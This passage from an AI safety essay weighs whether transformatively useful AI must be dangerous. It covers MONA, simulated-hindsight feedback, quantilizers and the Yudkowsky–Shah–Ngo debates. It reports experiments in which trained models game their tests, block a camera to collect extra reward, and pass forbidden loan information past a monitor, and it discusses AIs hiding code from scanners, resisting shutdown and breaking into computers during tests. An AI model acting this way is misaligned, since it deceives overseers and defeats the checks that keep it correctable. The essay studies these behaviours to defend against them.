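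A system can also change the conditions by learning from each run, so that later runs differ from earlier ones. If it can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, more tests will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Whenever the model, its tools or its setting changes, the organisers therefore have to ask the three groups for new lists and then start a new count. The lists matter most then, because people can think about what a new tool makes possible before the system has used it.

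## Training AI to use only strategies its overseers can foresee

Developers can also train a system to learn only strategies that its overseers can foresee. The methods researchers have proposed for this give some idea of what developers lose by ruling out other strategies. This helps in assessing the claim that transformative tasks need unforeseen solutions.

### Rewarding approval instead of results

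Christiano proposed an early version of this idea in 2014, under the name approval-directed agents. A goal-directed agent takes whichever action it expects to achieve its goal. Christiano imagined an agent, Arthur, that instead estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. If Arthur found a brilliant plan whose merit Hugh would not see even after long thought, it would expect a low rating and choose something else.

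Hugh only has to see the action's merit when he considers it, before anyone knows the results, and does not have to think of the action himself. Arthur is therefore limited to actions whose merit Hugh can recognise, and there are usually many more of these than Hugh would have listed.

Farquhar and colleagues had a similar aim in designing MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours a step for the reward it earns immediately and also for the rewards that tend to follow it. At each step, the system learns to maximise

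r₀ + E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r₀ is the reward for the current step and the second term is the total reward it can expect from the rest of the task. If an odd move tends to lead to a large reward ten steps later, training makes that move more likely, whether or not anyone understands why it works. MONA replaces the second term with a forecast:

r₀ + A

where A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

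A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve a step for its role in a plan. But the training doesn't reward a step for helping later in ways the overseer cannot foresee. This is how MONA is supposed to keep an AI inside the "spotlight" of strategies that experts understand.

MONA relies on the overseer to foresee an action's benefits, which is often easier than foreseeing its harms. The researchers imagine an AI that learns to make money by emailing people malicious code, which a scanner then detects. If developers used the scanner's results in ordinary training, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, because the overseer would see no benefit in it. The overseer wouldn't need to realize that compression could hide something.

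### The programming and camera experiments

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved simple programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program. Its reward depended on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good at these problems for training to improve it.

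After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was exploiting the gap in the scoring. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. It then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the scoring was the same, but the reward for passing tests no longer influenced how the model learned to write them. The model trained this way wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the MONA models earned less of the reward used in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. Models sometimes tried the trick during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

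The second experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned one point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. If the intended route takes five moves and the trick takes 15, the intended route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points and the trick earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favours the trick.

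For MONA, the researchers calculated approval from the score that a player who always did the task as intended could expect from the new position. Suppose such a player would need four more moves to finish after a push towards the hole, but eight after a push towards the camera. The approvals are then 0.96 and 0.92, so the agent pushes the box towards the hole.

In the experiment, agents trained with MONA did what the designers wanted. When the researchers let training count the rewards from a few more steps, the agent learned to block the camera more often as the number of steps grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors they could find a setting that gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera. An agent that always blocked the camera at the start also unlearned the habit under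 MONA training.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) re-examined the team's published data for a version of this experiment that used neural networks. After ordinary training, the agent used the trick in 91.5 percent of games. After training with MONA, it never used the trick and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of games.

Those figures depend on approval calculated from a perfect solution, which nobody will have for a task that people cannot yet do. Heath therefore tried approval from two simple classifiers, trained on examples to estimate how likely a move was to lead to the intended behaviour or to the trick. In the best run, the agent never used the trick but behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of games. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no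 opportunity to cheat. The result therefore does not yet show whether learned approval is safe or useful.

In a third experiment, a model reviewed loan applications. Ordinary training, but not MONA, led it to pass on information it was not supposed to use, in a form that a monitor missed.

In these experiments, MONA did not make the AI any worse at what the designers wanted. But every task had a good solution that a competent person could easily have thought of, such as sorting the list, and the researchers had designed the tasks so that the extra reward came from cheating. None of the tasks had an excellent solution that an overseer would fail to appreciate, so the experiments could not measure how much worse an AI would do by missing one. A better test would be to train a Go program using approval from human players and measure how much weaker it was than one trained on wins and losses.

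### Better than the overseer, but without Move 37

A system trained with MONA can become better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if A is how well an expert would do if they took over after the step, a system that always picks the step with the highest total will do at least as well as the expert. Suppose a Go player habitually plays a move that gives them a 50 percent chance of winning, when another move would give them 60 percent. The system will choose the other move, and many small improvements like this could make it much stronger than the player.

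The proof assumes that the approval is accurate. Each step is also judged by what the *expert* could do next, so a move that works only with a continuation the expert would never find gets a low score. The researchers think it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for a system trained with MONA to learn a move like Move 37, since the move relied on foresight that surprised people. This limit depends on the overseer, though, and today's professionals might well approve the move.

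How much the system loses also depends on what the overseer has to foresee. In the strictest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer works out how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help them do so. This limits the AI to plans that the overseer could carry out. The researchers think this is probably too restrictive, and expect that it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful a step is on the assumption that the AI will take the next ones. The overseer then has to recognise a good step but doesn't have to be able to complete the plan.

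An overseer could allow still more strategies by consulting a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on how useful a step will be. The AI could then use any strategy that those people understood. But the overseer would have to rely on them to report what they noticed. Traders who saw that the AI was cheating might bet that it would get a high score, and the overseer would approve the cheating without knowing it.

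In January 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they could do only limited harm. They advised developers to improve monitoring first. They thought MONA might become necessary once systems were capable enough to hide their reward hacking or prevent people from correcting it.

### When approval depends on real outcomes

Checking an overseer's forecasts against what actually happens can undo the benefit of MONA, even though it might seem safer. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, which involved summarising an application and then deciding on it. They had a separate model, which did not learn, make the decision, and used that model's score as the approval for the summary. The model writing the summaries soon learned to slant them in ways that influenced the decision, and the forbidden information affected the result again.

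The overseer in this version approved whatever led to a high score, including methods they would have rejected if they had understood them. If an overseer goes further and bases approval on the final reward after letting the AI finish the whole task in the real world, MONA becomes the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns a stored answer instead of solving the problem. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply. The AI also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful a step will be, because approval is part of its reward. The researchers recommend making steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but they do not know how small that would be for an AI far more capable than people.

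The MONA paper does not claim that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. MONA removes the incentive that training would otherwise create for them, but an AI may still find one by luck or cheat because of an aim it acquired elsewhere.

### Simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, recommend nearly the opposite of MONA, because they think people's forecasts are the weak point. Many chatbots learn from ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, before finding out whether the advice was any good. Such a rating is partly a forecast, and the chatbot can raise it by making people too optimistic. In one example, a chatbot trained on these ratings tells a customer who needs 8K resolution that two televisions have it, when neither does.

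Liang and colleagues have the evaluator give a rating only after seeing a language model's simulation of what the customer would decide and how that decision would turn out. The simulated outcome of buying a particular television does not depend on what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. During training, another language model played the customer and gave the ratings.

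The team then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people, who each had to decide whether to buy a product that met a given requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
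| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and 1 for the cheapest suitable product, with smaller positive values for more expensive suitable ones. Customers rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so immediate ratings did not show that one was misleading people.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree with this work's approach. They say that it deals with flattery, which takes a single step, and that feedback based on outcomes can encourage hacks that take several. For future superhuman systems, they think it would be safer to keep using forecasts and deal with single-step hacks in other ways.

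The two groups disagree because Liang and colleagues worry that the AI will distort people's forecasts, while Farquhar and colleagues worry that it will produce a result that looks good by means nobody understands. The result of the shopping task is easy to judge, because the television either has the required resolution or does not. The loan task was designed so that using forbidden information gave better results, and feedback based on results therefore rewarded the wrong behaviour.

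Hindsight also only helps with faults that people notice in the results. Someone who buys the single-hose air conditioner that Wentworth describes would probably still be satisfied after using it, so a chatbot trained this way could keep recommending it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long and complicated chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

One clear advantage of feedback from outcomes is that it can reward solutions whose merit nobody saw in advance. A good enough simulation of the rest of the game would have shown Move 37 leading to a win. Overseers give up such moves if they insist on forecasts, but to accept simulated results they have to trust both the simulation and their own judgement of the results.

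### Quantilizers

Another method restricts an AI's actions according to how likely people would be to take them, without asking an overseer to judge them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises this proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute. Taylor was concerned about systems that always choose the action with the highest score, because the score may leave out something that people care about. For example, a system designed to maximise trading profits might do so even if this crashed the market.

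Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks from these at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10 percent. Each action's new probability P then satisfies

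P(action) ≤ D(action) / q

where D is its probability in the trusted distribution. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system sampled directly from the trusted distribution. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the action with the highest score is one that people would choose once in 10,000 times, which was AlphaGo's estimate for Move 37.

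| q | Chance of choosing the top-ranked action | Limit on expected harm, relative to the trusted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 1% | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 10% | 1,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10,000 times |

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer makes the move only one percent of the time. To make it every time, we have to set q to 0.0001 and accept a limit of 10,000 times the original harm.

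The calculation is the same if the top-ranked action is a disaster that the score fails to penalise. Suppose the disaster would cost $1 million and all other actions are harmless. Sampling from the trusted distribution would lose $100 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would lose $10,000 on average, and one with q = 0.0001 would lose the full $1 million every time. No value of q allows brilliant moves while excluding disasters that are just as rare and score just as well, because a quantilizer's choice depends only on an action's score and its probability under the trusted distribution.

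Whether the higher limit is acceptable depends on how harmful the trusted distribution is. If sampling from it would cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, the limit with q = 0.0001 is one in 100,000. *When to use quantilization* explains that human behaviour might be a reasonable starting point because people who write a reward may forget some possible failures, but they should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Farquhar and colleagues add that the right distribution and the right q are hard to choose.

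The trusted distribution can also offer less protection as people change their habits. A system that only has to do well enough might do so by building another AI that maximises the score. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer could avoid this if handing over the task is very unlikely under the distribution. That condition was more plausible in 2015 than it is now, when many people routinely hand their work to AI agents.

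Quantilizers also have trouble with repeated decisions. Suppose a safe has a three-digit combination and a person would pick each digit at random, with a one in 1,000 chance of opening it. If correct digits score highest, a quantilizer that uses q = 0.1 for each digit will pick the correct one every time and open the safe. It can make each digit at most ten times as likely as it was for the person, but over three digits that limit grows to 1,000 times.

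The remedy is to apply q once to the whole combination, which lowers the chance of opening the safe to one percent. But this also makes a quantilizer very unlikely to choose long, unusual plans. If a good plan has ten steps and a person would choose each of them one time in ten, they would choose the whole plan once in 10 billion times. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer would choose it at most once in 100 million times. To choose it every time, q would have to be one in 10 billion, and the limit on expected harm would rise to 10 billion times the expected harm from the person's own choices.

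## How the argument changes with the meaning of "unforeseen"

The more often large tasks need strategies that nobody foresaw, the more developers lose by ruling such strategies out. Premise 1 of the usefulness-danger argument is that transformative tasks need them, and premise 2 is that nobody can reliably guard against a system that finds them. "Unforeseen" has to mean the same thing in both premises, so we can test the argument one meaning at a time.

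| Meaning of "unforeseen" | Do transformative tasks need such solutions? | Is it impossible to guard against a system that finds them? |
|---|---|---|
| The designers did not expect it | Almost certainly, but so do many trivial tasks | No |
| Experts would not have listed it | Disputed, and more plausible if somebody will resist the plan | Disputed |
| No human could conceive it | Nobody has shown this for any particular task | Very plausible, although general limits might still work |
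| Nobody could recognise it before seeing the results | Yudkowsky's item 30 asserts this for pivotal acts | Yes, if people want to use the solutions |

### Designers and experts

If "unforeseen" means that the designers did not expect the solution, premise 1 is easy to accept. A task as large as burning all GPUs involves thousands of decisions, and no design team would list them all before the system ran. But premise 2 is then false, since it would make a satnav dangerous for picking routes that its programmers never listed. Designers can also guard against solutions they did not expect by asking outsiders what they have missed, limiting what the system can reach, or stopping it when it does something odd.

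If "unforeseen" means unforeseen by experts, Yudkowsky's reason for premise 1 is that people would not be waiting for AI if they knew how to carry out a pivotal act. This reasoning leaves out tasks that people know how to do but lack the means to carry out. Engineers know how to bring clean water to every village in the world, but they lack money, labour and, in some places, peace. An AI that did millions of hours of competent engineering could change the course of the world using only methods that engineers would list. The RSA records came about similarly, through a known method and a great deal of cheap programming.

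Pivotal acts may be different, because somebody will try to stop them. In item 7, Yudkowsky writes that people cannot solve the problem now because their opponents are "roughly the same level as you". If experts would list a plan, the opponents' experts would list it too and could prepare for it. This makes premise 1 more plausible for contested tasks but does not prove it, because opponents can foresee a plan and still fail to stop it.

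Whether premise 2 holds depends on the kind of safeguard. A list of forbidden methods won't stop a method that no expert would list, but cutting off the system's internet access may stop that method along with many others. Experts might also reject a plan when they see it, even though they would never have thought of it.

### Any human, and anyone who has to approve the plan

Premise 2 becomes much stronger if no human could conceive the solution. Nobody can design a specific defence against a plan that no human can understand, or train staff to notice its early stages. But then premise 1 needs evidence that a particular task requires such a plan, and neither the air conditioner nor AlphaZero's chess shows this. Yudkowsky himself has conceived a general method for burning all GPUs, which is to release tiny machines that hunt them down, although no human could write out the exact steps today.

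He relies more on the difficulty of checking those steps. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) records a conversation from late 2021 between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, who is more optimistic and now leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind. In it, Yudkowsky describes megabytes of instructions for small manipulators to lay trillions of atoms in place, and says that no human could check what all of them were for.

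One person could read ten megabytes of instructions, about ten million characters, in a month of working days, but could not tell what the instructions would build. People trust programs without reading their machine code because programmers have read a human-readable version and a reliable tool has translated it. Overseers could ask for the same safeguards with tiny machines, but they would need a translation tool they trusted and enough knowledge of the field to understand the readable version, and nobody has either yet.

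If "unforeseen" means that nobody could recognise the solution before seeing its results, premise 2 is nearly true by definition. An overseer can still reject every plan they do not recognise, but then they get no use out of the system. More accurately, premise 2 is that nobody can both guard against these solutions and use them. The argument then depends entirely on premise 1, which in this sense is Yudkowsky's claim in item 30 that nobody can check any pivotal output beforehand. Researchers disagree about how much easier it is to check a solution than to find one, as the earlier comparison of Christiano and Wentworth showed.

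AI safety researchers at Google DeepMind also disagreed about this claim. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* lists items 5, 7, 9 and 30 among the most controversial within the team. Of these, items 5, 7 and 30 support premise 1.

### Changing the meaning halfway through

Someone can make the argument look stronger than it is by using an easy meaning in premise 1 and a demanding one in premise 2:

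1. Transformative tasks need solutions that the designers did not expect.
2. Nobody can both use and guard against solutions that people cannot recognise before seeing the results.
3. So a transformatively useful system is dangerous.

The conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because people might be able to recognise every solution that the designers did not expect. Similarly, a strong chess program has to play moves that its programmers did not expect, and nobody can learn from a move that no human can understand. But this does not mean that nobody can learn from a strong chess program, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves apparently did.

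Item 30 comes closest to this mistake. Yudkowsky begins with plans that we "wouldn't be able to make ourselves" and concludes that we will not be competent to work out all their results. The conclusion does not follow from that premise alone, but he supports it by saying that the AI will use knowledge about the world that we lack. In item 29, he adds that we do not fully know the world in which the plan will take effect.

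The strength of this reason depends on what people are missing. Suppose an AI designs a bridge using an additive that makes concrete twice as strong. Engineers who would never have thought of the additive can test a few blocks, then check the rest of the design with what they already know. A plan that depends on many new facts is much harder to check. If it depends on 1,000 of them, and the test of each is 99.9 percent reliable, the chance that every result is right is about 37 percent, assuming the errors are independent. The facts may also interact in ways that separate tests would miss. So Yudkowsky's inference is plausible for a plan built on a whole new science, but weak for one that adds a few discoveries to familiar engineering.

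Other pessimists avoid the problem because they do not rely on foresight. Rob Bensinger's *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* attributes the danger to instrumental strategies, steps such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any goal. Bensinger sees "no obvious way to avoid dangerous instrumental strategies" in systems capable of a pivotal act. Anyone who has read the literature expects these strategies, at least in general terms. If Bensinger is right, an AI can be dangerous even though people have spent years predicting what it will do.

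### The ability to search

Yudkowsky's list also contains a way to repair the argument. In item 8, in the edition that MIRI publishes, he writes that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved will also solve problems they would rather leave alone. Nobody can build a system that is able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because driving either takes the same skill. We can restate the usefulness-danger argument in these terms:

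1. Transformative tasks need a system that is very good at finding ways to bring about outcomes in the world.
2. A system that is very good at this can find ways to do great harm as readily as ways to do good.
3. So a transformatively useful system is dangerous.

In this version, an unforeseen solution is a sign that the system searches well, but the solution itself does not create the danger. The argument no longer depends on who failed to foresee what. The conclusion also follows from the premises, because "dangerous" here means able to do great harm.

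A real example comes from drug design. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described a program that proposed new molecules and marked down any it predicted would be toxic. When they changed the score to reward toxicity instead, without changing how the program searched, it proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX.

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that the same is true of getting around people. In the late 2021 conversations, which MIRI also published, he compares a plan to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. To hit the target, the plan needs ways to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it when mirrors are in the way. People who try to shut the AI down affect the plan as fog affects the laser. A system that is good at overcoming obstacles will therefore be good at overcoming its operators, unless something makes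 it treat them differently.

### Whether good aims carry over as well as ability does

The drug program could always find poisons, but it looked for them only after people changed the score. Shah makes this objection more generally. He agrees that plans with very large effects require a system that forecasts consequences and looks for ways around obstacles. He thinks this is frightening only to the extent that the system is "aimed" at a bad goal, and he sees a real chance that its goal will be good enough to avoid catastrophe without much special effort.

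This affects how worried people should be, but it does not refute the repaired argument, which already allows that a system with the right aims would do no harm. In their conversation, Shah and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether good behaviour learned on safe tasks will last when the system takes on powerful ones. Yudkowsky thinks the two situations are too different. Shah answers with Yudkowsky's own example of cars, saying that nobody would accept that a robot trained only on blue cars is bound to drive red ones badly. Good aims might also carry over to a new situation if driving skill does.

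Yudkowsky replies that he expects the ability to carry over but not the willingness to accept correction. Item 21 of his list gives a reason. If a system overestimates the strength of steel, its bridges will fall down wherever it builds them. But if a system wants people to *believe* they are better off, while its overseers want them to *be* better off, both aims lead to the same behaviour in training, where the overseers can check, so nothing corrects the system's mistaken aim. Yudkowsky's main example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception.

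Shah does not see why Yudkowsky is so confident. He thinks there is no strong reason to expect good aims either to carry over or to fail. Item 21 does describe a real difference between beliefs and aims, since false beliefs lead to errors even where no overseer is looking. How much this matters depends on how far a powerful system's situation differs from those in which people could test its aims, and nobody has yet observed a system that could take over the world. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah still expected people to foresee problems and work on them in advance, though he accepted that there is some risk when AIs become powerful enough to take over.

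A system might also have no lasting aims. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is pressure towards having them. The "coherence arguments" in the title start from the losses that inconsistent preferences cause. Someone who prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to Athens and Athens to Paris would keep paying a small fee to change their holiday and end up where they started. A system that removes such inconsistencies behaves more and more as if it were pursuing a goal. This gives some reason to think that a very capable system will have aims, but it does not show that the aims will be bad.

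### Narrow systems

Item 8 is convincing about cars because driving a red car takes the same skill as driving a blue one. It would be much less convincing about chess and driving. AlphaZero searches extremely well, but only among legal chess moves, and its skill does not help it do anything else. Richard Ngo, who debated Yudkowsky in 2021, began his written case by observing that AIs far from fully general had already solved several of the field's "grand challenges".

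So premise 2 of the repaired argument requires useful tasks to be related to harmful ones as red cars are to blue ones. Designing a medicine and designing a poison are related in this way, but proving theorems and manipulating politicians may not be, though a system trained on most of what people have written will learn something about both.

Some people hope to make a general system narrower by controlling what it knows. A commenter quoted in *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* suggests hiding facts about physics and human biology so that the AI could not model the world well enough to take over, and using only the solutions that people can verify. This could work for a system that studies pure mathematics. But a system needs to know a lot of biology to be much help with disease, and it may then be able to work out some of what its makers have hidden.

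Another suggestion is to let the AI state plans but not carry them out. Shah points out that such a plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out did not realise what it would do. He thinks this and similar measures might be enough until AI is capable of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky objects that asking for a weak, safe system to do world-saving work is like asking for "nonwet water". He thinks that plans powerful enough to save the world in human hands are also powerful enough to destroy it, and that an AI whose plans are too weak for either is useless.

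His reply assumes that people cannot tell a plan that saves the world from one that destroys it. If they could, having them carry out the plan would be a great improvement. So although the repaired argument doesn't use the word "unforeseen", what people can recognise still matters once someone proposes that humans carry out the AI's plans.

### Guarding against an outcome without foreseeing the method

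People can often prevent an outcome without knowing what would have caused it. Many traffic lights in the United States have a separate monitor that switches the junction to flashing red if two crossing roads get a green light at once. The monitor works whether the cause is a software bug, a short circuit or something no engineer has thought of. A limit on how much money an AI can spend works the same way.

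This is a good objection to premise 2 of the original argument in every sense of "unforeseen". The people who installed the monitor only had to foresee the collision, so a working monitor will stop even a method that no human could conceive from giving two crossing roads a green light at once.

One reply, suggested by Soares's laser, is that the safeguard is itself an obstacle. The traffic monitor has to cope with accidental faults, but an AI trying to get two green lights would look for a way to disable the monitor, or persuade a technician to. To protect the monitor, people have to think of ways to attack it, so they again have to foresee methods. They may still be better off, because guarding one device is easier than guarding everything it protects.

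A pivotal act also creates a difficulty that the traffic lights do not. People can tightly limit a system's effects if the task needs only small ones, but an AI that burns all GPUs must have access to machines all over the world. Any safeguard has to allow that access and still block everything terrible that it makes possible. A drug design program outputs only descriptions of molecules, so people can limit its effects by controlling which molecules a laboratory makes.

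### Chess, the Riemann hypothesis and cancer

The size or difficulty of a task is therefore not enough to settle whether the argument applies to it. In later online comments, Ngo tested the pessimists' argument on tasks that included beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and taking over the galaxy. He conceded that looking for a system able to plan the conquest of the galaxy would very likely produce a dangerous one. The same reasoning clearly fails for chess, where people have had superhuman programs for decades, and he guessed that it would fail for the Riemann hypothesis too. He wanted to know what determines whether it holds for curing cancer.

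Participants in the discussion suggested that it matters how hard the task is and how much contact it involves with the rest of the world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is very hard, but a proof is just a series of statements. Founding a large company is hard and also involves customers, employees, rivals and governments. One participant argued that a system able to beat established competitors with a real product would be close to being able to outwit people in general.

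This explains the clear cases but not where the line is. Ngo objected that nobody had given a reason for drawing it at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

Other participants thought that even chess was unsafe for a sufficiently powerful system. One imagined asking a powerful system that knows about the outside world for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The system tells the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about an affair and deliberately loses. An ordinary chess program cannot do this, because its makers have limited it to chess moves and given it an exact description of winning.

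Ngo replied that he was asking about the *first* AI able to do each task, not the most powerful one imaginable. Humans came to dominate the planet before any of them could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution made them much better at gaining power than at abstract mathematics. An AI might develop in the opposite order and become very good at science while still bad at taking over.

That is the right question if developers stop at the first system that can do the job. In practice they keep building stronger ones, and a hospital will use whichever model is current. Ngo's point still suggests that there may be a period when AI can do a lot of valuable science but can't take over. How long that period lasts depends on how quickly the other abilities catch up.

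Curing cancer falls on both sides of the line because it involves very different jobs. An AI might propose a molecule, which scientists test in cells, animals and small groups of patients before anyone uses it widely. They may still miss a slow side effect, as the thalidomide case shows, but they do not have to trust the whole plan at once. If the AI runs the whole effort, it has to raise money, direct laboratories and negotiate with regulators. Those jobs require influence over people, which would also be useful for taking control.

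Yudkowsky could accept that a safe AI might cure cancer and still hold that no safe AI could carry out a pivotal act, since a cure would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. But a cure would be transformative in the ordinary sense, so the usefulness-danger argument is more plausible for pivotal acts than for transformative tasks in general. Anyone who agrees with Critch that many institutions should reduce the danger piece by piece has less reason to think the world needs a pivotal act.

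### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds

One of Ngo's examples is no longer hypothetical, because Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two very different ideas. The argument is based on one that the mathematician Stepanov used on an easier analogue of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method relies on functions that equal zero many times over at the same point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to get the same effect by chaining together copies of a construction called a theta lift. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum up to a million needs a thousand. Alpöge was astonished, but adds, "And yet, what else could it be?"

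So an expert had foreseen part of the general method. He did not expect one of the decisive steps, but found it natural once he saw it. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he published the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics in it.

People could still confirm that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard library's statement of the hypothesis. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) points out that these checks do not explain the proof.

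Mathematicians may understand the proof sooner than the first reports suggested. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called his figure of 250,000 pages a joke. The real length is about 60,000 pages, which would take less than two years to read at the rate assumed earlier. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

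Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this shorter version has passed all the checks too. He has also written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still relies on 13 statements it does not prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes how human experts have already done this kind of work for an AI proof of a weaker result.

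The proof is a counterexample to the idea that people can never safely use a solution they did not foresee. Experts had not listed its decisive steps, and no human yet understands all of it, but mathematicians can rely on the theorem. The proof also fits Ngo's guess that an AI might be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could take over the world.

The theorem-proving example does little to refute item 30, which is about pivotal acts, because proving a theorem does not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of example in 2021, predicting that optimists would think of an AI that gives mathematicians hints for proving theorems, then realise he would call it too weak to matter. Most plans for changing the world also cannot be checked the way Lean checks a proof.

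The proof came from Claude, a general-purpose AI, rather than a narrow system like AlphaZero. Claude models have also broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The proof therefore shows that the *task* is safe, in the sense that its output can do no harm until somebody uses it. It is not evidence that the system's other abilities are safe, which is what item 8 is about.

### The opposite argument

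The argument that an AI is safe because people anticipated its solutions has a similar structure:

1. People anticipated the solutions that the system will use.
2. People can guard against solutions that they anticipated.
3. So the system is safe.

To support premise 1, people have to anticipate every harmful solution that the system might use. Usually they show only that the designers know how they want the system to do the task. The racing boat's designers were right that finishing the course would score well, but they did not anticipate the solution that the boat found in the lagoon.

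That makes the claim of safety harder to establish than the pessimists' warning, because a single harmful solution that everyone missed is enough to cause a disaster. Tests cannot show that no such solution exists, since a rare one may not appear until the system is in wide use.

The problem remains whichever assessor we choose. Experts who would have listed the harmful solution can help only if somebody asks them. Even if some human could have conceived it, the people responsible for the safeguards may not have. Overseers who would recognise a bad plan on sight still have to see it before the system acts. Premise 2 can also fail, as it did when Anthropic tracked a type of misbehaviour for months before switching off live internet access in its tests.

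Optimists can also change the meaning of a word partway through an argument. In his conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky accuses them of doing this with phrases like "an AGI that just helps humans". He says they imagine the AI handing over complete instructions for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. People could anticipate everything important about the hint but almost nothing about the nanotechnology, so the optimists are describing two different AIs.

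Shah agrees that people should keep these cases apart, and offers more specific ones. An AI could label the parts of a neural network in terms that people understand, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave. Yudkowsky thinks such tools would show that a system was dangerous but not how to fix it. When somebody proposes a weak but safe use of AI, he often asks why people are not already paying humans to do the same work. He says that if helping researchers review the literature could save the world, it would be worth spending at least $50 million on that today.

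That question works well against proposals to save the world with something trivial, but less well against tasks that require a huge amount of work. For example, no one could afford to hire enough people to examine every part of a large neural network. An AI that examined every part might use only methods its overseers had listed and still achieve something they could not.

The opposite argument holds for a system that cannot use any solution its overseers have not approved. Suppose a traffic controller can choose only from 12 sequences of lights, and engineers have checked each one. They have anticipated everything it can do with the lights. MONA is weaker, since it removes a reason for learning unapproved strategies but does not make them impossible. Even with the traffic controller, the engineers have to foresee the effects as well as the sequences. All 12 may prevent collisions, but if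 nobody thought about ambulances, one might hold an ambulance at a red light for several minutes.
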